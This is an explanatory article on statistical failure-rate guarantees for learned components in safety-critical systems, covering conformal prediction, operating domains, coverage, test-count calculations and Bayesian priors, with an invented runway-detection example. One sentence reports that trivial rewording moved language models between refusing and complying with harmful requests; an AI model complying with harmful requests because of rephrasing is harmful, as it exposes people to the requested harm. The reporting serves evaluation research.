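# Statistical guarantees for machine-learning systems in a limited operating environment

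## What a statistical guarantee about a learned system says

A statistical guarantee for a machine-learning system is an upper limit on how often the system fails under stated conditions, together with the probability that the method used to calculate the limit gives a correct one. Engineers use these guarantees for systems with a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Examples include networks that detect pedestrians for a self-driving car or find a runway in a camera image. Engineers usually can't prove that such a component gives the right answer for every input, but they can bound how often it fails within its operating environment, the stated conditions in which operators may use the system.

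*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the "tolerance regions" of the 1940s, which statisticians built to contain, say, 90% of future observations with 99% probability. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a similar two-part guarantee to machine learning, called "probably approximately correct" learning, in which the learner has a high probability of picking a rule with a low error rate.

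### Why a trained network has no complete specification

For conventional software, a written functional specification states what each part must do, and engineers check the code against it. When the part is learned, a set of training examples replaces that document, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. No one can collect an example of every possible input, so "this specification will always be incomplete". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the field's slogan for this situation, "data is the new specification". Writing the missing document by hand is no easier, because an engineer would have to state, in terms of pixel values, what it means for an image to contain a car.

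A network can fit its training examples for a bad reason. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Even a network that makes no errors on its training images may make them on new ones, so verification has to rely on testing. The error rates measured in testing are high by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can reach, and call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

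### A test score, a proof and a statistical bound

Three different claims can follow from checking a learned component. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) expresses them in a common notation, which makes them easy to compare. Let f(x) be 1 if the component fails on input x, and 0 otherwise.

A test score is the average of f over the n inputs that somebody happened to try:

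(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

A test score describes only the inputs tested. Suppose a component fails on 90 of 10,000 independent test images, a score of 0.9%. That does not establish a failure rate below 1%, because a slightly worse component could easily have scored the same by chance. At 99.9% confidence, the data support only an upper limit of about 1.2%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accounts for this by requiring the observed rate to be below the permitted rate by a margin that depends on the number of tests. A score may also be a poor guide to performance when the test inputs differ from those met in use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which trivial changes of wording moved language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

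A deterministic guarantee is a proof that f(x) = 0 for every x in a stated set. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a case where such a proof is feasible. An aircraft collision-avoidance network takes a few numbers as input, such as the range and bearing of the other aircraft, and a table gives the correct advisory at every point of a discrete grid. Engineers run the network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network errs. The network combined with these corrections is provably correct at every grid point. The method requires the table, which is a complete specification, and no such table exists for runways in camera images.

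A statistical guarantee is a claim that the failure rate is at most ε, made at confidence level 1−δ:

P(failure rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the failure-rate limit and δ (delta) is the probability that the procedure goes wrong. Unlike a proof, the claim can hold even if the component fails on some inputs, provided those inputs are rare enough in use. Bensalem and colleagues rank it below a deterministic guarantee for that reason, but they consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice for systems in uncertain environments. Whether regulators should accept the weaker claim is disputed.

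### An invented example: finding the runway

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A network receives a camera image from an aircraft on a daylight approach to one particular airport and returns the runway's position. A failure is an error larger than a stated tolerance. The network also outputs a confidence score with each position, which is used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. If the score is too low, the system abstains and the crew continues without it.

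The developers want at most 1% failures among the images the system accepts, at 99.9% confidence, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. They have 10,000 labelled images that they kept out of training, each from a different approach. The 1% limit applies to accepted images rather than all images. If a system accepts half of all images and fails on 1% of those, it fails on 0.5% of all images.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) attaches statistical guarantees to several runway-detection networks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) states its operating environment as ranges, including 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track, up to 4° to either side of the path, and up to 10° of roll. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway image datasets, published work on vision-based landing rarely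 describes its operating environment in detail.

### What each probability ranges over

The formula contains two probabilities, one inside the other, and readers often confuse them. Written out in full it is:

P over calibration data [ P over new inputs (failure) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the failure rate over the inputs the system will receive in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. Engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. In the runway example, the failure rate is the long-run share of accepted images on which the position is wrong.

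The outer probability is over the random choice of the 10,000 calibration images. By chance, the developers could draw unusually easy images, which would make a poor system look good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the limit fails only if the developers draw a bad calibration set, which happens with probability at most δ.

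An experiment in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong without the outer probability. It used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels intended to contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The task was to name the tissue type in microscope images of the colon. Averaged over many calibration sets, the method met the 90% target even with only ten images in each. But 19% of the ten-image sets produced a system whose prediction sets contained the true label less than 85% of the time. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. With ten images and a 90% target, the method sets its cut-off at the most difficult of the ten, so the result falls below 85% when all ten come from the easiest 85% of cases. The probability of that is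 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A hospital calibrates once, so its results depend on the one calibration set it drew, and an average over many sets gives it little assurance. With 200 images per set, the shortfall disappeared.

The 99.9% in the runway example describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular network meets its limit. If 1,000 teams each had a network that truly fails on 2% of accepted images, which is above the limit, and each ran the procedure on fresh data with δ = 0.001, on average at most one team would pass. Any certificate issued would be false, even though the procedure's guarantee holds. To put a probability on one network, an assessor would also need a view, formed before testing, of how good such networks tend to be.

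The guarantee also does not cover each individual input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall. The forecasts could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Similarly, if 1% of accepted images show low sun on a wet runway, the runway network could fail on all of them and still meet its limit.

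Without assumptions about how the data behave, no useful guarantee can hold for each input separately. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that a method with such a guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from isolated values that recur with positive probability. They then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if all the errors fall in a single tenth of the population, the error rate there is only 5%. Their main theorem is that no method can meet this weaker guarantee in an essentially better way.

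An average failure rate limits how common the bad conditions can be, but it does not identify them. If the network fails on 1% of accepted images overall, at most 2% of accepted images can come from conditions in which it fails at least half the time, because a larger share would push the average above 1%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops this kind of argument, based on Markov's inequality, into formal bounds for prediction sets.

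### Three quantities that people call a threshold

Engineers use the word "threshold" for three numbers that have little to do with one another.

| Quantity | What it is a cut-off on | In the runway example | How developers get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The network's confidence score for one image | For instance 0.83 | They compute it from calibration data |
| Failure-rate limit (ε) | The share of accepted images that fail | 1% | They or a regulator choose it beforehand |
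| Confidence level (1−δ) | The probability that the procedure yields a true bound | 99.9% | They or a regulator choose it beforehand |

A network that outputs a confidence of 0.99 may be wrong one time in twenty, because a confidence score only has to rank answers sensibly and need not be a true probability. The most common mistake is to treat a confidence threshold of 0.99 as a failure rate of 1%. The failure rate for a given score has to be estimated from calibration data.

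Levy and Perl assign the choice of ε, the acceptable failure probability, to a public authority because they consider it a value judgement that carries legal liability. They leave only the measurement to engineers. Symbols vary between papers and sometimes within one, so anyone comparing two guarantees should first check how each symbol is defined. Levy and Perl's paper uses δ for the acceptable failure probability and ε for the range of permitted inputs, then uses δ again for a cut-off on the confidence score when describing its measurement tool. Bates and colleagues use α for the limit on the average loss.

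### Why a very small failure rate is not zero

Engineers sometimes describe a component as "near-deterministic". Here that can only mean that ε is very small, and sampling never brings ε to zero. A component with true failure rate p passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. If the runway network failed on one image in a million, it would pass 10,000 tests without a failure about 99% of the time, so engineers could not use that result to tell it from a perfect network. Even with no failures in 10,000 accepted images, the smallest limit the developers could claim at 99.9% confidence is about 0.07%. More tests lower that limit, but no finite number of them can rule out every positive failure rate. The collision-avoidance network avoids this problem only because its engineers checked every point of a finite grid instead of sampling.

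### Calibration data, independence and exchangeability

A calibration set is labelled data that developers keep out of training and use to set a threshold or a bound. They keep it separate because the network has been fitted to its training images and so makes fewer errors on them than on new ones. Bates and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds even if the training data come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data and the data met in use come from the same one. The runway developers could train on simulated images, provided they calibrate on real ones.

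Most guarantees of the form above assume independent sampling, meaning that each calibration image is drawn from the operational profile and no draw affects another. Some results need only a weaker property, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration data and the new data would leave their joint probability unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) illustrates the difference with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. They are not independent, because when one is 0, the other is three times as likely to be 1 as 0.

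Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, such as the 90% in the tissue experiment, but not for the two-part, high-confidence guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the two-part guarantee needs the calibration sample to get close to the true distribution as it grows, which exchangeable data need not do. For example, if 10,000 video frames from one randomly chosen approach are shuffled, they are exchangeable, but they share the same light, weather and windscreen, and their failure rate is that of one approach. For the guarantee, they are close to a single observation. This is why the runway developers take one image per approach and treat the approaches as independent.

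Neither assumption holds when the data come from a different source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, each with prediction sets built to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. On held-out patients from the original dataset, four of the five met the target. On patients from another source, a sample of the hospital database MIMIC-IV, each model's sets contained the true diagnosis less than 25% of the time.

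## Defining the operating environment and what counts as a failure

Before anyone can measure a failure rate, developers have to state the conditions in which the system may operate and which outputs count as failures. They usually define the operating environment by listing parameters and giving each a permitted range. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these parameters into conditions outside the aircraft (such as rain or the brightness of a camera image), the aircraft's own state (such as altitude or roll) and the health of its equipment (such as a failed sensor). For the runway network, developers might specify daylight, one named airport, clear air or haze, a distance of at most 3 nautical miles from the runway, at most 10° of roll and a camera that is working normally.

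Ranges alone permit combinations that never occur, because parameters depend on one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed varies with the weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider many of these relations "almost impossible to define beforehand", so they derive the environment from recorded operations. Their method scores every possible condition between 0 and 1 by how close it lies to recorded ones, and includes the condition if its score reaches a cut-off. Because the method ignores how often each condition occurred, it produces a set of conditions without probabilities, as a handwritten list does. A statistical guarantee also needs the probabilities.

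### One environment, two failure rates

Suppose the runway network fails on 0.2% of accepted images in clear air and on 6% in haze (invented figures, like the rest of that example). Its overall failure rate is

P(clear) × 0.2% + P(haze) × 6%

If 10% of accepted images show haze, the rate is 0.78%, which meets the 1% limit. If half of them do, it is 3.1%. The network and the list of permitted conditions are the same in both cases, and only the operational profile differs. The network meets the limit as long as less than about 14% of accepted images show haze.

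In general, the failure rate is the sum of f(x) × Op(x) over all inputs x, where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input. Bensalem and colleagues equate this sum with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems.

Developers can deal with the dependence on haze by claiming an average figure for one stated profile of conditions. This requires the least testing, but a hazy winter can make the claim false. They can instead make a separate claim for each condition, here 0.2% for clear air and 6% for haze, so that each operator can work out the average for its own weather. This requires a separate sample for every condition and more confidence in each limit. For 20 limits to all hold together at 99.9% confidence, the simplest method is to establish each one at 99.995%.

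A worst-condition claim uses only the 6% rate for haze. It holds for any mixture of clear air and haze, since an average can't exceed its largest component. Because 6% is above the 1% limit, the developers would have to improve the network in haze, make it abstain there, or remove haze from the operating environment. The claim still depends on a profile, because haze varies in density and the 6% is an average over the haze in the test data.

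The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rule for automatic landing systems, *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), combines an average claim with a form of worst-condition claim. The probability of touching down less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway should be at most 10⁻⁶ when wind, landing weight and other variables follow their expected distributions. It may rise to 10⁻⁵ when a single variable is at its most adverse value and the others vary as usual. The 10⁻⁶ limit is also an average over all the runways the aircraft might use, so EASA accepts 10⁻⁵ for a particular airport.

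### Domain coverage

All of these claims depend on test data from the conditions they cover. Domain coverage is how completely the data span the operating environment, and it is hard to achieve because each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. Ten parameters with five ranges each give almost ten million combinations. Real test sets are far smaller. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), a runway-detection paper, uses a test set of 683 images from only 38 approaches at 10 airports. If the weather and time of day stay constant during an approach, those images can show at most 38 combinations of airport, weather and time.

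EASA's guidance asks for complete coverage but leaves the method open. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose one:

1. Merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out which of the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety.
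4. Divide each range into bins, with finer bins where small changes matter more.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test. Coverage is sufficient only when all of them do.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has five inputs: the relative altitude of the other aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time to closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 values). These give 55,296,000 combinations. The other aircraft flew level in all their simulations, so they reduced its vertical speed to a single bin. They did the same with the previous advisory, reasoning that it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. That left 192,000 combinations.

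Next they removed encounters that could not become a conflict in the time available. With τ seconds to closest approach, only relative altitudes up to

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

matter, because the aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 53.3 feet per second and a conflict means passing within 100 feet. At 10 seconds the bound is 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million records from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, and the procedure produces a list of the missing combinations for engineers to simulate next.

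Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, meaning that it discards no safety-relevant combination. That is convincing for the altitude bound, which relies only on how fast the aircraft can move, but less so for the other steps. Leaving out encounters in which the aircraft are already separating assumes that the network under test won't issue a wrong advisory that could turn them back towards each other. Collapsing the previous-advisory input accounts for a ninefold reduction, but a fault that appears only after one particular previous advisory would then not show up in the count.

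One test per combination also gives little information about how often the network fails there. A network that fails on half the inputs for a combination could still pass its single test. Stefani and colleagues accept this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Full coverage also does not ensure that the data have the right proportions. In a follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared similar simulation data with a target distribution for each parameter. They recommend basing the target on real operations where possible, and otherwise on simulation, physical reasoning or expert opinion, in that order. For relative altitude, the data filled about 90% of the bins but clustered within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target spread across 2,800 feet either way. This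 counted as a "fail" on one measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but as "good" on another, Cramér's V.

The target was itself an expert assumption, and Stefani and colleagues concede that real encounters may also cluster near zero. They check each parameter separately, so a test set could contain the right shares of haze and low sun but no approach with both.

If developers know the failure rate in each condition, they can correct for a test set that contains the conditions in the wrong proportions. For example, the runway network has a raw failure rate of 3.1% on a test set that is half haze, and reweighting to 10% haze gives 0.78%.

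### Adding up the failure rate cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. Their formula for the failure rate λ of a classifier is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies.

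They first make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that each cell should have only one correct label. They then estimate Opᵢ by smoothing the density of the collected data, and estimate λᵢ by running the network on random points in the cell. If all the labelled data in a cell share one label, they treat that label as correct. If the cell contains no data, they use the label that the network predicts most often there. If it contains conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as a failure.

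Their worked example classifies points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. For images the number of cells is astronomical, so they compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the density of the compressed data, and test only a sample of cells around known images. Dong and colleagues obtained these results, where "adversarial" means training on deliberately perturbed images:

| Data and training | Error on test data | Estimated failure rate λ |
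|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| MNIST handwritten digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The method assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile. If the test data do too, the test error already estimates λ, and the two columns should roughly agree, but they differ by factors of up to 50. One likely reason for the low estimates is that the method scores a network as perfect in empty cells, even if it is wrong throughout them. The high estimate for CIFAR-10 comes from errors on artificially perturbed images. The method assumes these images are spread evenly through each cell, but nobody knows how often a camera would produce them.

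The confidence limits are also doubtful. For the points in a square, the paper gives a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which would give a limit of about 0.88% using the variance it lists. The printed limit matches the formula only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation. The calculation also treats the errors in all cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. For images, it ignores the uncertainty in each cell's probability and error rate.

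They applied the method to three practical systems. In a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate. In a real wheeled robot that reads five traffic signs, adversarial training cut average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The third system was CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Here the method agreed with a direct estimate from 100,000 random samples. This is the most reassuring result, but the problem has few dimensions.

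The size of the input space does not affect the bound from a simple failure count. If the runway developers draw 10,000 independent images from the operational profile, they get the same bound whether each image has a thousand pixels or a million. Dong and colleagues use cells partly because they believe that simple sampling needs too many tests when the input space is huge, but cells are more useful when the available data have the wrong proportions or when developers want to know where the failures are.

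### From a hazard to a failure criterion

A failure rate also requires a rule for deciding whether the system failed each test. EASA's landing rule is an example for a whole aircraft. Under it, a landing counts as off the runway if an outboard wheel is more than 21 m from the centre line of a runway 45 m wide, a limit 1.5 m inside the edge. For structural overload, one of the accepted checks is a limit on the rate of descent at touchdown.

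For a component, engineers must work backwards from the accident. Dong and colleagues did this for the underwater vehicle with a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through each flow of data and ask what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong. A wrong value from the object detector could bring the vehicle too close to the structure it was inspecting. They then drew part of a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. Once engineers decide how rare the accident must be, they can use such a tree to work out how often the detector may misclassify an object. Dong and colleagues give no such figure for the vehicle. They suggest the average performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but warn that data on it may be lacking.

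The analysis also shows which errors matter. Mistaking a red traffic light for green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake mainly causes delay, so developers may set separate limits for the two. The runway network's error tolerance should probably depend on distance, because an error of 0.1° in the direction of the runway amounts to about 10 m sideways at 3 nautical miles but only about 26 cm at 0.08 nautical miles.

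Developers must also decide what counts as one test. Dong and colleagues count only the image in which an object first comes into view, so that they can treat the tests as independent. Similarly, the runway developers take one image per approach. Failure criteria are harder to write for networks that control a machine. Bensalem and colleagues point out that an error rate suits object detection fairly well, but for control by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), engineers must translate the safety requirement into a numerical reward.

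### Wrong labels and unlisted conditions

A test compares the network's outputs with labels, so it measures how often the two disagree, which can differ from the failure rate when labels are wrong. If wrong labels change whether the output is counted as correct on a fraction e of images, the true failure rate can be up to e higher or lower than the measured rate. With a measured rate of 0.9% and e = 0.5%, the true rate could be from 0.4% to 1.4%, before allowing for sampling error. More test images would not narrow that range. The most dangerous case is a mistake that labellers made in both the training and test data, because the network may learn to repeat it and the test will count the result as correct.

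Errors in the recorded conditions cause similar problems. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "inlier" for data that fall inside the operating environment because of a data-handling mistake, such as a confusion of units. An image taken 2 km from the runway but logged as 2 nautical miles passes every range check and counts towards the wrong distance bin.

The list of conditions may be incomplete. Kaakai and colleagues call an input a "novelty" if it satisfies every listed condition but would fall outside the environment if the developers had listed one more parameter. Snow on the runway would be an example if the list included only light, haze, distance and roll. A claim about the average failure rate can still hold despite such an omission. If the calibration images come from real approaches throughout the year, snow appears in them as often as it does in use, so the measured failure rate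 includes its effect.

If the developers collected all their images in summer, the claim does not hold in winter. Suppose that 2% of accepted winter images show snow and the network fails on every one. The failure rate then rises from 0.78% to about 2.8%, even though every approach satisfies the written conditions. A runtime monitor that checks only the listed parameters would not detect the snow. Deriving the environment from recorded data, as Christensen and colleagues do, would not help either if nobody had recorded whether there was snow.

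## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The simplest failure-rate claim comes from a series of tests without any failure. A component whose true failure rate is exactly ε passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, and a worse component has a smaller chance. The developers therefore need enough tests to bring this probability down to δ:

(1−ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1−ε)

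For the runway network, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 6.908 / 0.01005 = 687.3, so the developers need 688 accepted images without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 6,905. When ε is small, n is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level increases the number of tests much less. At a limit of 1%, 95% confidence takes 299 tests and 99.99% takes 917.

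For systems that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of tests. To show a failure rate of at most one per billion hours at 95% confidence, they need about 3 billion failure-free hours (ln(20) × 10⁹), or roughly 340,000 years.

### Tests with some failures

A plan that allows no failures rejects many good components. A runway network with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, has only a 50% chance of getting through 688 images without a failure. Developers can allow for some failures with the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If they see k failures in n tests, their upper limit is the failure rate p that satisfies

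Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would have a probability below δ, so the developers can exclude those rates at confidence level 1−δ. With k = 0 the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. For a limit of 1% at 99.9% confidence, it gives these plans:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a network with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
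|---|---|---|
| 0 | 688 | 50% |
| 1 | 920 | 77% |
| 2 | 1,119 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,640 | 99% |
| 10 | 2,407 | over 99.9% |

If the runway network accepts all 10,000 calibration images, the developers can claim the 1% limit with up to 70 failures, a measured rate of 0.7%.

Some calculations replace the exact formula with a normal approximation, which is poor when failures are few. With no failures, the approximation gives an upper limit of zero for the failure rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises well-known estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using it. By those estimates, automated cars would need to drive between 5 and 30 billion miles to show that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

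### Stopping when the results look good

The exact bound assumes that the developers chose the number of tests beforehand. Suppose they instead run 688 tests and stop if there are no failures. Otherwise they continue to 920 tests and stop if there has been only one failure. If there have been more, they continue to 1,119 tests and allow two. Each row of the table is valid by itself, but this procedure gives a network just over the 1% limit three chances to pass. Its probability of passing is 0.10% at the first check, 0.07% at the second and 0.05% at the third. The total is 0.22%, more than double the δ that the developers would report. If they kept testing indefinitely, a network barely over the limit would almost certainly pass eventually.

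Developers can avoid this by fixing the plan in advance or by dividing δ among the planned checks, here a third of 0.1% for each. Trying many confidence thresholds on the same data and keeping the best one causes a similar error. A network retrained after a failure is a new component, so earlier successes don't count towards its claim. It also needs fresh test images if the developers used the old ones to repair it.

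### Why testing alone can't show ultra-low failure rates

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set out the classic argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

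They also examined two apparent ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another way to support a low failure-rate claim is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident failures were much more common than independence predicts. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

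Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A runway network can process stored images much faster than aircraft land, but developers still need a separate approach for each image. They would need about 3 billion approaches to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per approach.

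Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" reliability levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

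*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the argument to road vehicles. US drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

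Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "silly" in a mailing-list discussion because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting such vehicles operate on a mass scale in the first place. Data from a large fleet can show afterwards that it was safe, but collecting the data exposes the public to the risk.

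### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule uses only the test results. Strigini considers this unrealistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Strigini therefore treated the problem as Bayesian inference, in which an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing and updates them as results arrive.

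Assessors can rarely justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates, and its shape affects the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied to road vehicles, needs only a partial statement. For example, the assessors might have confidence θ that the failure rate is at most p₀, a value below the limit ε. The method then uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with this statement:

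1. It places the whole probability θ at p₀, the worst rate that the statement allows for a good system.
2. It places the remaining 1−θ just above ε, where a bad system has the best chance of passing.
3. It updates both by Bayes' rule after n tests without a failure.

The resulting confidence that the failure rate is at most ε is

θ(1−p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1−p₀)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−ε)ⁿ]

Any other distribution that fits the statement gives at least this much confidence. The result is a probability about one particular system, which the zero-failure rule does not provide.

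Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before any driving, that a vehicle's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. They then need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the vehicle's rate is no higher than the human rate. If they start at 50% confidence, they need 300 million miles, so any saving depends on their initial confidence, which they can't check by driving the vehicle.

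Prior evidence reduces the required testing much less when the claimed failure rate is ultra-low. An assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10 billion hours needs another 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in a billion hours. Ten thousand failure-free hours would raise the confidence only from 90% to 90.0001%. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about aircraft, where flying before certification adds almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence.

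A single failure also reduces the confidence from the basic calculation to zero, because the least favourable distribution then places the good systems at a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. To continue, assessors have to assume a lowest failure rate that the system could plausibly have.

Dong and colleagues propose their cell-by-cell estimate as a source of the prior confidence that this earlier Bayesian work assumed. But that estimate differed from the measured test error by factors of up to 50, so it would be a weak basis for a 90% prior.

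### Simulating rare failures

Developers can also make failures more frequent in simulation and correct for having done so. In importance sampling, they draw tests from a distribution q that favours dangerous conditions instead of the operational profile p, and weight each failure by the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the tests:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

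Suppose the runway network fails half the time when dense haze and low sun coincide, which happens on one approach in 10,000, and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.005%, and 10,000 ordinary tests would probably show no failures. If the developers instead simulate 5,000 approaches with that combination and 5,000 ordinary ones, they see about 2,500 failures, each weighted by about 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 2,500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 0.005%.

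The weights are accurate only if the operational profile is. If the combination actually occurs on one approach in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The developers must also sample every condition in which the network fails. Suppose the network also fails on every wet runway, and 1% of approaches have one, but the test distribution includes one only once in 100,000 tests. Then 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of including no wet runways. In that case, the estimate misses nearly the whole failure rate, and the test results don't reveal the error. Drawing half the tests from the operational profile prevents this, because no failure can then have a weight above 2.

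Splitting estimates the probability of failures that develop over time. The developers define stages of increasing danger, such as smaller and smaller distances from an obstacle. They run many simulations, save the state of each one that reaches the first stage, and start new runs from those states with fresh random disturbances. They repeat this at every stage and multiply together the fractions of runs that reach each next stage. With six stages and a one-in-ten chance of reaching each from the one before, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage give about the same precision as 18 million ordinary simulations. Subset simulation applies a similar series of stages to a model's random inputs.

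Splitting requires failures that develop through measurable stages and a simulator that can restart from a saved state. A vehicle drifting towards a barrier gets measurably closer before it hits, but a network that is correct on one image and badly wrong on the next may have no such intermediate stages.

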